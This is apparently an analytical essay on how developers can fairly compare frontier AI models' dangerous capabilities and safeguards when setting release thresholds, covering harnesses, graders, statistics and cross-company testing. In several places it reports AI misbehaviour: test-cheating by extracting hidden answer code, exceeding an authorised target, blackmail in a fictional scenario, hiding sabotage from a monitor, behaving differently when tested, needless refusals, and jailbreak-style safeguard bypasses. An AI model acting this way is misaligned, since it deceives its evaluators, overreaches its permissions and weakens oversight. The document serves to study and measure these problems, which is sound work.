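| Worst measured peer | 75% | 90% |

The lowest of several noisy scores tends to understate that model's true rate, because a score is more likely to be the lowest if measurement error pushed it down. In this example every peer's true rate is 4%, but the lowest of three measured rates would average about 3.5%, and the lowest of nine about 3.1%. The highest of three would average about 4.5%, which makes the worst peer look more dangerous than it is and gives a marginal-risk claim too much support.

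Testing the apparent winner again with new requests removes this bias. The second result will average 4%, because nobody selected it for being low. A tester can therefore use one round to choose the peer and another to set the threshold.

Larger tests help less. With 4,000 requests per model, the typical error halves and the lowest of three peers averages about 3.7%. But Heron would still beat the best peer only one time in four, because four equally safe models are equally likely to finish first, however small the gaps between them. The developer also needs a margin if an equally safe model is to pass reliably. If Heron were allowed to score up to one percentage point worse than the best of three peers, it would pass about 73% of the time with 1,000 requests per model and about 97% with 4,000.

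Another remedy is to pool the results. If the three peers really are equally safe, the tester can combine their 3,000 requests into one estimate with a typical error of about 0.36 percentage points. Pooling would be a mistake with the original rivals at 2%, 5% and 9%, because the pooled rate of 5.3% would describe none of them. Partial pooling, which moves each measured rate towards the group's average, is usually better. The rates move further when chance could explain more of the differences between them. If chance and real differences contribute equally to the spread, a peer that measured 3% in a group averaging 4% would count as 3.5%.

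In the Chrome test, GLM-5.3's success rate was 12.2% and Mythos Preview's was 13.7%. Even if every attempt was independent, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so another run might well have put GLM-5.3 ahead.

### One set for all risks or one for each

A model's rank in one subject is weak evidence of its rank in another. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, but four months behind on its general index. AISI cautions that its hacking results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. Attackers can also use one model to plan a cyberattack and another to ask about pathogens. A marginal-risk claim therefore needs a separate comparison set for each risk, as in OpenAI's clause and the EU's reference-model test.

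Using a separate comparison set for each risk can produce a minimum standard that no existing model meets. Suppose one rival has a failure rate of 2% in biology and 8% in hacking, and another has 7% and 3%. If the best rival sets the limit for each risk, the limits are 2% for biology and 3% for hacking, and neither rival meets both. The standard may still be fair if a developer could adopt both rivals' classifiers, but it may be impossible for any model to meet if the two low rates depend on conflicting design choices.

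Noise also matters more when a model must pass several separate tests. If Heron and its three peers were equally safe on all four of the EU's systemic risks, and the errors on the four tests were independent, Heron would beat the best peer on all four tests about once in 256 attempts. It would beat the median peer on all four once in 16 attempts, and the worst peer about once in three. With 4,000 requests per test and the one-point margin, it would pass all four against the best peer nearly 90% of the time.

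### Frozen or updated

For their biological thresholds in May 2025, Anthropic measured a model's help to attackers against the online resources of 2023, while Amazon compared its models with whatever was currently available, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). A fixed baseline year prevents what the Forum calls a "shifting goalpost", where each new model seems to add little because everything else has improved too, even as its absolute capabilities become dangerous. But the Forum also thinks a fixed year may prove too inflexible, and it treats the right baseline as an open question.

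Which models belong in the set depends partly on the purpose of the comparison. A marginal-risk claim concerns what attackers have now, so it needs a current set, although a threshold that follows the market can drift over many releases. Hosted models should be removed when their developers withdraw or repair them, while open-weight models should stay. A set used for a minimum standard can keep old entries for longer, because a rival's 2% result from last year shows that 2% is possible even if the model is no longer on sale.

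For each release decision, the developer should fix the comparison set before it sees its own model's results. Heron, at 4%, passes against the median of rivals at 2%, 5% and 9%. Excluding the 9% model would lower the median to 3.5%, and Heron would fail, while excluding the 2% model instead would raise it to 7%, and Heron would pass easily. Because there may be good reasons for either exclusion, a choice made after the results are known deserves little trust.

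Competing models may come out during testing, as two did with gpt-oss. Under a cautious rule, these models could justify more tests or a stricter standard immediately, but could not justify fewer tests or a looser standard until the next decision.

### When the new model leads

If attackers can't obtain any comparable model, the comparison set for a marginal-risk claim is empty. The new model's marginal risk is then all the risk it adds beyond the older tools attackers have, and the developer has to use its absolute threshold instead. It shouldn't loosen its definition of "comparable" to include a weaker model, because that would understate the risk the release adds.

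A release now would give attackers access months earlier and take that time away from defenders, though a leading developer may still argue that it makes little difference because open-weight models will catch up within months. While access to Mythos Preview was restricted, approved defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A public release could also help open-weight models catch up sooner, because other developers can train their models on the released model's answers. And the forecast of when they will catch up may be wrong for the capability in question, even if it fits the average well.

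A workable minimum standard is easier to set, because less capable rivals can still show how well a classifier resists attack, even if their low overall failure rates mean little. The new model should block at least as large a share of harmful requests as the best-protected rival. It probably needs to do better, because each request that gets through will give an attacker more help than a less capable model would. For honesty and staying within scope, the developer can compare the model with its predecessor.

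The comparison set may be empty for one risk but not for others. A model that leads in hacking but is ordinary in biology can have a full set of peers for biology, but those peers can't justify a looser limit on hacking.

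## How closely must test conditions match?

A developer that has chosen its comparison set still needs scores it can fairly compare. Scores depend on the test as well as the model, and changing the test software, time limit or scoring rule can shift one model's score by more than the real gap between two models. If a developer compares its own score from one test with a rival's score from another, the difference may mostly reflect how the tests differ.

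| Condition | How a mismatch changes the score |
|---|---|
| Model version | Developers can update a model without renaming it, so two testers may measure different models |
| Safeguards | Refusals and classifiers hide what a model can do |
| Harness | Better memory and tools let the same model finish longer tasks |
| Reasoning effort and budget | More thinking, time or text lets a model solve tasks it would otherwise abandon |
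| Number of attempts | Each extra attempt adds a chance of success |
| Elicitation | Better prompts, further training or human help bring out more ability |
| Grader | Graders differ in what they accept, and in how they treat cheating |
| Task version | Testers may use different subsets or corrected editions of a benchmark |
| Contamination | A model that met the tasks in training can recall answers instead of working them out |
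| Evaluation awareness | A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in use |

Testing two models with identical settings can be unfair. A harness that works well for one model may severely limit another, and a prompt that gets past one model's refusals may not work on another. Testers can give both models the same tasks, grader and budget, but they should aim to put equal effort into finding a suitable harness and eliciting each model's capabilities, which is harder to check than whether the settings match.

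### The harness

The largest published effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Models are scored on how efficiently they solve the games compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations instead of cutting them off.

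| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% also come from different effort settings. At high effort in both harnesses, the gap is 45 points instead of 37.

No simple adjustment could correct for these differences. Reasoning effort changed Astra's score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about three in the other, where Astra had almost no room to improve. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Matching the models by cost wouldn't have matched their reasoning effort either, because the Standard run with no reasoning cost more ($49,791) than the one at maximum effort ($26,098).

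OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the benchmark's official harness had lowered the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

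Many news stories then compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and that the outlet's own launch coverage had mistakenly made the same comparison. With both models in the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so Astra is still far ahead, but by 55 points rather than 92.

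ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. OpenAI recommends that people comparing models use the settings in its own products. OpenAI obviously benefits from settings that raise its scores, but its recommendation makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker who pays for access can turn on the same features. A developer should therefore judge danger by its own model's best score, and also run a common harness to find out how much of any gap comes from the software. If the two harnesses rank the models differently, the developer hasn't yet shown which is more capable.

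Security tests show similar effects on a smaller scale. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a benchmark from the security company Semgrep for finding flaws that let one user reach another user's data. The score combines the share of real flaws found with the share of reports that are correct. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, while two set-ups of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own purpose-built pipeline scored 53% to 61%. GLM-5.2's lead over Claude Code was therefore two or 11 points, depending on the set-up.

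### Budget and attempts

Testing every model under the same limit can still favour one of them. *CyberFactory* (2026) compares several models on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, with the same harness and one hour per task. This removes many differences, but if a hosting company runs one model at half the speed, that model gets about half as many steps in the hour. A limit on tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, avoids this problem but penalises a model that writes at length.

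Testers can check whether the token limit matters by raising it. When AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones on short hacking tasks, it allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then allowed 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed model as before, which is much better evidence than a result from a single budget.

AISI also gave each model five attempts per task. Extra attempts matter a great deal when success is rare. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

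1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In the Heron example, the new model gave usable help on 4% of requests and the worst rival on 9%. Suppose Heron's testers tried each request once, but the rival's testers tried each five times and counted a failure if any attempt worked. The rival's rate per attempt could then be as low as 1.9%, because 1 − (1 − 0.019)⁵ is about 9%. In that case the rival would be the safer model, since Heron's rate after five attempts would be about 18%.

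These figures somewhat overstate the usual effect, because repeated attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together. But the direction of the effect is reliable, so a published failure rate means little without the number of attempts.

### Safeguards and refusals

When a model refuses a hacking task, the test doesn't show whether it could have done the task. SaferAI, the risk management organisation, had this problem when it compared GLM-5.2 with leading closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

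If SaferAI had scored each refusal as a wrong answer, Opus 4.7 would have appeared very poor at hacking. It might be better at it than GLM-5.2, which SaferAI found to be a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on hacking and biology tasks overall. The refusals do show that users get much less help with hacking from Opus 4.7 when its safeguards are on, at least with SaferAI's methods. Testers should therefore report refusals and wrong answers separately, and leave the capability result blank if too few tasks remain after refusals are excluded.

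Switching safeguards off for one model but not the other can also distort tests of behaviour. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The comparison is fair only if OpenAI also tested Astra without its production safeguards, because those safeguards might otherwise have blocked an attempt that Astra made.

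A mismatch in safeguards matters more for larger models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared the dangerous knowledge and skill that open-weight models showed with and without their safeguards. They tested two model families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that the difference grew with model size. Testing a small and a large model with safeguards on may therefore make them look closer in capability than they are.

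### Elicitation

An attacker with enough skill can improve a model before using it. For example, *CyberFactory* trained the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 on security tasks to produce OpenAegis, which solved 58.1% of CyberGym tasks, compared with 29.6% for the original. GLM-5.2 solved 43.3% without such training, so it ranked above the original Qwen and below the trained version.

That result doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would rank with the same training. The gpt-oss comparison has the same limitation, because only OpenAI's model had the extra training.

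Human help counts as elicitation too, and testers should record it. In one of the Anthropic tests that Kumari describes, a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws into a working attack in eight hours at a cost of $20.40. It also needed 20 minutes of a person's attention. Another model tested with no human help might fail at the same task because it lacked one useful hint.

Evaluators can put equal effort into testing each model by giving equally skilled attackers the same number of hours and letting them adapt. This is fairer than running an identical list of prompts on every model. If a developer has spent a year strengthening its model against certain jailbreaks, running those jailbreaks on a rival's model mainly tests whether the rival prepared for them.

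### Graders and cheating

Graders make mistakes, and when real failures are rare even a few false alarms can dominate the result. Suppose a model truly gives usable help on 2% of requests, and a grader catches 90% of these cases. If the grader also wrongly flags 3% of the harmless answers, the measured rate is

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 4.7%.

If the grader wrongly flags only 1%, the measured rate falls to about 2.8%. The same model could therefore fail a 3% threshold with one grader and pass it with another. Using the same grader for both models helps, provided it makes similar mistakes on each. But a grader that mistakes confident writing for useful help would penalise whichever model sounds more confident.

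The treatment of cheating had an even larger effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's results. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

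| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust.

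The rule for scoring cheating can also change a model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos when METR counted cheating as failure. The highest estimate would have put Sol far beyond what METR's tasks can measure.

No single way of scoring cheating suits every purpose. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 62.5% if the tester discards the 20 tasks. Without cheating, it would have solved between 50 and 70. Counting cheating as failure can make a model that cheats often look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. A cautious developer would therefore use the highest figure for its own model's dangerous capabilities and the lowest for a rival's when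 claiming that the rival's model is already just as dangerous. How often each model cheats is also worth comparing, as a measure of behaviour.

Cheating rates also depend on the test. METR thinks the harness prompts and exact task wording can influence them. Testers also find more cheating when they have more access to the model. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, which a tester using a rival's public service may not get. If a developer reads its own model's reasoning but sees only the rival's answers, it will catch more of its own model's cheating than of the rival's. More of the rival's cheats will then count as successes, making the rival look more capable than it is. When comparing the models, graders should use only the kinds of evidence they have for both.

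### Task versions and contamination

Two testers may use the same benchmark name for different tasks. Sol's 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3 came from the public games in the official harness, but its widely quoted 7.8% probably came from the less public set on which ARC Prize reports its main results. AISI avoided this problem by using only 70 of its 96 short tasks when comparing new models with older ones, so that every model had attempted the same tasks.

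Public tasks can leak into training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering benchmark that CAISI had written and considered uncontaminated. CAISI still thought GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight coding model at the time. Contamination may explain part of the difference, though the tests also contained different tasks and may have used different harnesses.

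When contamination inflates a rival's capability score, a marginal-risk claim becomes easier to make, because attackers seem to have better tools than they do. Contamination in a safeguard test makes the rival look safer, which weakens the claim. If a company trained its classifiers on a public list of disguised weapons requests, the classifiers might block 98% of that list but a much smaller share of new requests. Testing with new, private tasks reduces both problems.

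A test based on one generation's known failures will also tend to make the next generation look good, even if the newer model has different weaknesses that nobody has found yet. OpenAI designed the test on which Sol scored 48% and Astra 0% after studying the Hugging Face break-in, and Astra came out after the break-in. Astra's result is encouraging for that failure, but weaker evidence about its behaviour in general.

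### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is, particularly in tests of honesty and obedience, where the model can usually choose to do what the tester wants. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI reports that it can also make a model look worse than it is. Some models that reason a great deal about the test itself, which OpenAI calls metagaming, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

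That could reverse a ranking. Suppose a new model ignores warnings in 6% of tests but only 3% of real cases, while a rival that rarely notices tests ignores them 4% of the time in both. The rival would look safer in testing even though it is less safe in use. OpenAI found that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, which suggests that rankings often hold. But a peer threshold with a margin also depends on the size of the gap between models, and a finding about one group of models may not apply to every developer's models.

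A low rate of detected misbehaviour may also mean that a model has learned to avoid detection. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. It also saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A developer can't rule out this possibility by comparing detected rates alone, however many tests it runs.

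### Re-running real conversations

OpenAI makes tests look more like ordinary use by taking real conversations, removing identifying details and having different models continue from the same point. For work that involves tools, a separate language model simulates the tools' responses, using a copy of the project's files and a record of what the tools returned in the original session. The model being tested can then take an action that wasn't taken in the original session and still get a plausible response.

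Testing models on fixed conversations keeps the users and tasks constant, which ordinary monitoring can't do. If one model mainly helps programmers and another mainly helps students, their rates of misbehaviour in use depend on their users as well as on the models. Fixed conversations also cover complicated situations that a test designer might not think of.

OpenAI acknowledges that an inconsistent reply from a simulated tool can reveal that the situation is artificial, and that more capable models are better at noticing. It also warns that ordinary use may contain few or none of the most serious failures, so a sample of conversations could miss them. To find these failures, it lets auditing agents repeatedly change the task and search for ways to make a model misbehave. This search is good at finding failures, but it adapts to each model and doesn't produce a rate that testers can easily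 compare.

Comparing models from different companies would add difficulties. A developer would have to send its users' conversations to a rival, which its privacy rules might forbid even with names removed. The rival's model would also have to continue conversations in which the developer's model had written the earlier replies in its own style, perhaps with unfamiliar tools. One remedy is to start half of the conversations with each company's model, but that needs the rival's cooperation. Without that cooperation, the method is much more useful for predecessor thresholds than for peer thresholds.

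### What "no worse than" requires

Even perfectly matched tests leave chance. Suppose a peer fails on 20 of 500 requests, or 4%, and the new model fails on 25 of 500, or 5%. The difference is one percentage point, with a standard error of

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 500 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 500) ≈ 1.3 points.

The 95% interval for the difference extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −1.6 to 3.6 points. The new model could be slightly safer than the peer or nearly twice as bad. Because the interval includes zero, the test hasn't shown a difference, and a developer might be tempted to report that its model is no worse.

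If a new model passed whenever the difference between its failure rate and a peer model's wasn't statistically significant, developers could pass more easily by testing less. With only 50 requests per model, the peer might fail twice and the new model six times. That difference isn't statistically significant, so the new model would pass despite failing three times as often.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden on the developer. The new model passes only if the upper end of the interval is below the margin m:

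(new rate − peer rate) + 1.96 × standard error < m.

With a margin of two points, the new model in the example doesn't pass, because 3.6 is greater than 2. This is stricter than giving Heron a one-point allowance on the measured rates, because the margin must also cover the uncertainty. If the peer fails 20 times in 500, the new model can fail no more than 18 times, because with so few requests it needs a lower measured failure rate than the peer to show that it isn't much worse.

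The number of requests each model needs is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²,

where p is the true failure rate of both models. For p = 4% and m = 2 points, this gives about 1,500 requests per model. An equally safe model would then pass 80% of the time, and a model that was really two points worse would pass only 2.5% of the time. With 500 requests per model, the equally safe model would pass little more than a third of the time. A one-point margin would require about 6,000 requests per model.

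Developers need fewer requests if they give both models the same ones and compare the results request by request. Suppose that in the example both models failed on the same 15 requests, the peer failed alone on five and the new model failed alone on ten. The difference is still one point, but the interval narrows to about −0.5 to 2.5 points, because requests that are hard for both models no longer add noise. The new model still misses the two-point margin, but at this level of agreement about 600 shared requests would be enough, instead of 1,500 per model. OpenAI's re-run conversations allow the same kind of comparison.

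Repeated attempts at one task add less information than new tasks. AISI's 70 short tasks, with five attempts each, produce 350 results per model. If the correlation between attempts at the same task were 0.5, these would be equivalent to about 117 independent results. Treating every attempt as independent when calculating uncertainty would make the comparison look much more precise than it is. The expert level has only eight tasks, so each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the score at that level.

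A score of zero also needs a confidence interval. If a model never fails in 50 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. After 500 trials without a failure, that upper limit is about 0.6%.

Marginal-risk claims need the same calculation for capability. In the Chrome test, Claude Mythos Preview had 56 successes and GLM-5.3 had 50. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for Mythos Preview's lead runs from about −3 to 6 percentage points. Mythos Preview could therefore succeed about 50% more often than GLM-5.3, and a developer with these results couldn't claim that its model's lead was below five points.

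### Ten runs of a cyberattack

Large samples are expensive when tasks are long. AISI ran each model ten times on its 32-step simulated attack. Suppose one model completes the whole attack in six of its ten runs and another in three. This would be weak evidence that the first model is better, because two equally capable models would show a gap at least that large fairly often by chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37. The 95% intervals for the completion rates are about 26% to 88% for the first model and 7% to 65% for the second.

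If the true rates were 60% and 30%, a tester would need about 40 to 50 runs of each model for a good chance of detecting the difference. This would cost around $4,000 per model at the $85 per run that AISI estimated for two Claude models. A frontier developer can easily afford that for a release decision.

AISI also counts how many steps a model completes, which is more informative than success or failure alone. But the steps aren't independent, since a model that gets stuck at step 11 never tries step 12. GLM-5.2 progressed much like Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a stall could come from a lack of hacking skill or from trouble sustaining a long plan. Better planning tools in the harness might solve only the second problem.

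The simulated networks also lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. Even though both models face the same conditions, their ranking could change on a defended network. A model that sets off many alerts might finish the attack more often than a stealthy one in the simulation, but less often against a company that monitors its network.

### A minimum protocol

Few developers could match every condition perfectly, but they can make it possible to tell which differences remain. At a minimum, a developer should:

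1. Write down the claim, the comparison set, the margin and the number of trials before it sees its new model's results.
2. Record the exact version, date, safeguards, reasoning effort and other settings for each model.
3. Test both models on the same tasks within a few days of each other, with some private tasks that neither could have seen in training.
4. Use a common harness and then each model's best known harness, and spend equal time on elicitation.
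5. Set the same token limit and number of attempts, then raise the limit to check whether the ranking changes.
6. Hide the models' names from the graders, report refusals and technical errors separately, and calculate the result both with cheating as failure and with cheating as success.
7. Look for signs of evaluation awareness in both models, and repeat a sample of tests with the most artificial details removed.
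8. Pass the new model only if the whole 95% interval is within the margin, after allowing for repeated attempts at the same task.

If a reasonable change to the harness, grader or budget reverses the result, the developer should treat the comparison as unsettled and rely on its absolute threshold. An outside tester running these tests would need the same records as the developer.

### Rivals behind a public interface

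Developers can reach many rivals' models only through a public website or a paid API, so they can't turn off the safeguards, read all the reasoning or prevent an update during the test. A workable rule is to test the rival's model as an ordinary customer could, give the new model at least as much help and attack it at least as hard, and let any remaining difference in test conditions count against the new model.

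Safeguard tests can understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. If testers break through a rival's safeguards on 5% of requests, a more determined attacker might manage 9%. A developer that uses the 5% as its minimum standard is then holding its own model to a stricter standard than if it knew the higher figure. Using the 5% in a marginal-risk claim also errs towards caution, because it understates what attackers can already get from the rival's model. The developer should test its own model against the same attacks, plus any stronger ones its staff know about.

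Capability is harder to measure, because refusals can leave no usable score. If a rival's model refuses nearly everything, as Opus 4.7 did in SaferAI's hacking test, the developer should record that the model's safeguards held against the methods tested and treat its capability as unknown. The developer shouldn't use a high score that the rival published from a test without safeguards to argue that attackers already have that capability.

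Even under this rule, the rival could look more capable than it is if it saw the tasks in training or if its hidden reasoning conceals cheating. For a marginal-risk claim, the developer should therefore count only successes on private tasks and check how the rival reached each one, as far as its visible actions allow.

To detect unannounced updates to the rival's model, the developer can run the same small set of tasks on it at the start and end of testing. If the results change by more than chance would explain, the developer should restart the tests. The rival may also suspend the testers' accounts, a safeguard that real attackers would face too. The developer should record how many requests it made before the suspension, and not count unsent requests as successful blocks.

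## Whose results should count, and on what proof?

A developer that wants to loosen a release threshold because of a rival's result should have an independent evaluator confirm that result first. It can accept weaker proof when the result would make the threshold stricter, because a mistake then wastes the developer's time and money but doesn't expose anyone to a more dangerous model. Peer results come from four sources, which differ in what the tester can see and what it would like to find.

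| Source | Access | Likely bias | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's own report | Parameters, training data and every version of the model | Makes the rival's model look safe | Only what the rival publishes |
| The releasing developer's test of the rival | A public service, or the parameters of an open-weight model | Makes the rival look dangerous or badly protected | The method, if the developer publishes it; anyone can repeat a test of an open-weight model |
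| A joint exercise | A public service with some safeguards relaxed | Each company uses tests it knows well, and neither wants a quarrel | Two reports, each of which the other company saw before publication |
| An independent evaluator | Anything from a public service to selected internal records | The evaluator may depend on the developer for access or income | Methods and results, minus any redactions |

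A rival's bias is often less of a problem than the releasing developer's. If a rival understates its model's failure rate, the error favours caution, whether Heron's developer uses the figure as a minimum standard or in a marginal-risk claim. But if Heron's developer tests the rival's model itself, it benefits in both cases from finding a failure rate of 9% instead of 5%.

Boasts about capability are an exception, because when one developer exaggerates its model's skill, others can more easily claim that their own models add little marginal risk. A mild example is Z.ai's ranking of GLM-5.2 in coding, which CAISI's own benchmark didn't support.

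### What a rival's report leaves out

Even the better model reports omit details that a threshold would need. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Reed and colleagues chose these three reports partly because they were unusually detailed for spring 2025.

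STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how the test works and who or what grades it, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline for comparison, and how the developer interpreted the results. At most 23 apply to any one test, because some depend on whether people or software did the grading and others on whether there was a human baseline.

The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a test with long written answers about biological threats. The best-reported test for Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best-reported test for Gemini met 5 of 19. When each criterion is judged by the best example from any of the reports, the three companies together met 16 at least partly, including 8 fully. None of them gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or the results that would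 have changed its conclusion.

Omitting the exact version of a test is much worse than some other omissions, because it makes the score unusable as a peer threshold. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer, and o3 tied with its predecessor, o1, at 59%. When the test's creator, SecureBio, later asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If another developer's model scored 50% on the harder version, comparing that score with OpenAI's 59% would make the model look less capable than o3, when it was probably more capable.

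A developer can't use a score if it doesn't know which safeguards were on or how many questions the test had. Anthropic disclosed that one of its private tests of bioweapons knowledge had 33 questions. At a score of 50%, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 33), or about 9 percentage points, so the 95% interval would span roughly 33% to 67%. That is far too wide to tell whether a model is a few points above or below a threshold. Without an example question, outsiders also can't tell whether the test covers simple facts or the planning an attacker would need.

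Missing elicitation details matter less if the rival's capability score is high. More effort would usually have raised the score further, so it can still be used as a minimum estimate of the model's capability, unless the rival used tools or expert help that attackers lack. A missing human baseline matters little when comparing two models, but the comparison alone doesn't show whether both are dangerous. Reed and colleagues found that Gemini's report compared it only with other Gemini models. When they added scores from human experts, Gemini outperformed the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

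A rival may have good reasons to keep some details secret, since they could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest that the rival show these details to an outside party, which could then vouch publicly for the method. This would be enough for many peer comparisons if the outside party also confirmed the test version and the safeguards.

Many rivals publish no results that a developer could check. The Future of Life Institute compared seven developers' reports on models released up to mid-2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave numerical results for chemical and biological tests. Meta reported that it had run such tests but gave no figures, and the institute found none for DeepSeek R1, xAI's Grok 3 or Zhipu AI's GLM-4. Reports have probably improved since then, and Reed and colleagues thought they were already improving in 2025. Still, a developer that relied only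 on published reports would mostly compare itself with the companies that test most carefully, and would learn least about the open-weight models that matter for a marginal-risk claim.

### Testing the rival yourself

A developer can fill that gap by testing the rival's model. The result deserves more trust when the developer's testing choices worked against its own interest. For example, OpenAI gave extra training only to its own model, gpt-oss. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so OpenAI couldn't have used that choice to manufacture a case for release.

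A developer's result is also more credible if others can repeat the test. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, for example, but anyone who doubts Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards are easy to bypass can download the model and test them. Nobody can repeat a test on a hosted model once its developer has replaced it, so the tester should at least keep the full transcripts and let an outsider read them.

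### The joint exercise of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more balanced arrangement in June and early July 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters on the service, that would have interfered with the tests. They exchanged results to catch serious misunderstandings, then published their reports on the same day in August.

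| Test | Who ran it | Main result | Obstacle to using it as a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users asking for help with serious harm | Anthropic | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were similarly cautious; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more often | The scores depend heavily on which of 250 starting scenarios the auditing model explored |
| Needless refusals in the same scenarios | Anthropic | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4 | The scenarios were extreme |
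| Blackmail in a fictional company | Anthropic | 9% of samples for o3, 1% for o4-mini | Anthropic had to alter the scenario for these two models |
| 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly better than the Claude models | Grader errors explained most of the difference |
| Questions about facts and people, without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 gave more right answers but also more false ones | The ranking depends on how one weighs a refusal against a mistake |
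| Scheming in 13 scenarios, with 100 runs of each | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the companies | OpenAI had developed nearly all the scenarios against its own smaller models |

Neither company presented the figures as a fair ranking. OpenAI warned that differences in access, and each company's familiarity with its own models, made exact comparisons difficult. One of its tests replayed conversations in which human testers had found weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. Claude did well on it, as one would expect, since the testers hadn't been trying to break Claude.

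Anthropic had the opposite problem with tools, because its test software used a text format built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with that format in about 6% of all conversations. Anthropic's models were much better at hiding sabotage from a monitor, but Anthropic attributed most of that gap to software that discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. It couldn't include the stronger o3-pro because its software didn't work well with that model's interface.

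Anthropic's two methods also gave different results for o3. In the long simulated conversations, o3 behaved at least as well as the Claude models on most measures. When Anthropic ran a different auditing agent 50 times on each model, o3 no longer had an advantage over Claude on misuse. A developer could have accurately quoted whichever result made its own model look better.

The exercise was still a useful check on bias because both companies reported findings against their own commercial interests, which are more believable than findings that favor the tester. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models. OpenAI found Claude slightly better than o3 at following its developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them. After reading a large sample of answers by hand, OpenAI also discounted most of its own models' apparent lead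 on jailbreaks.

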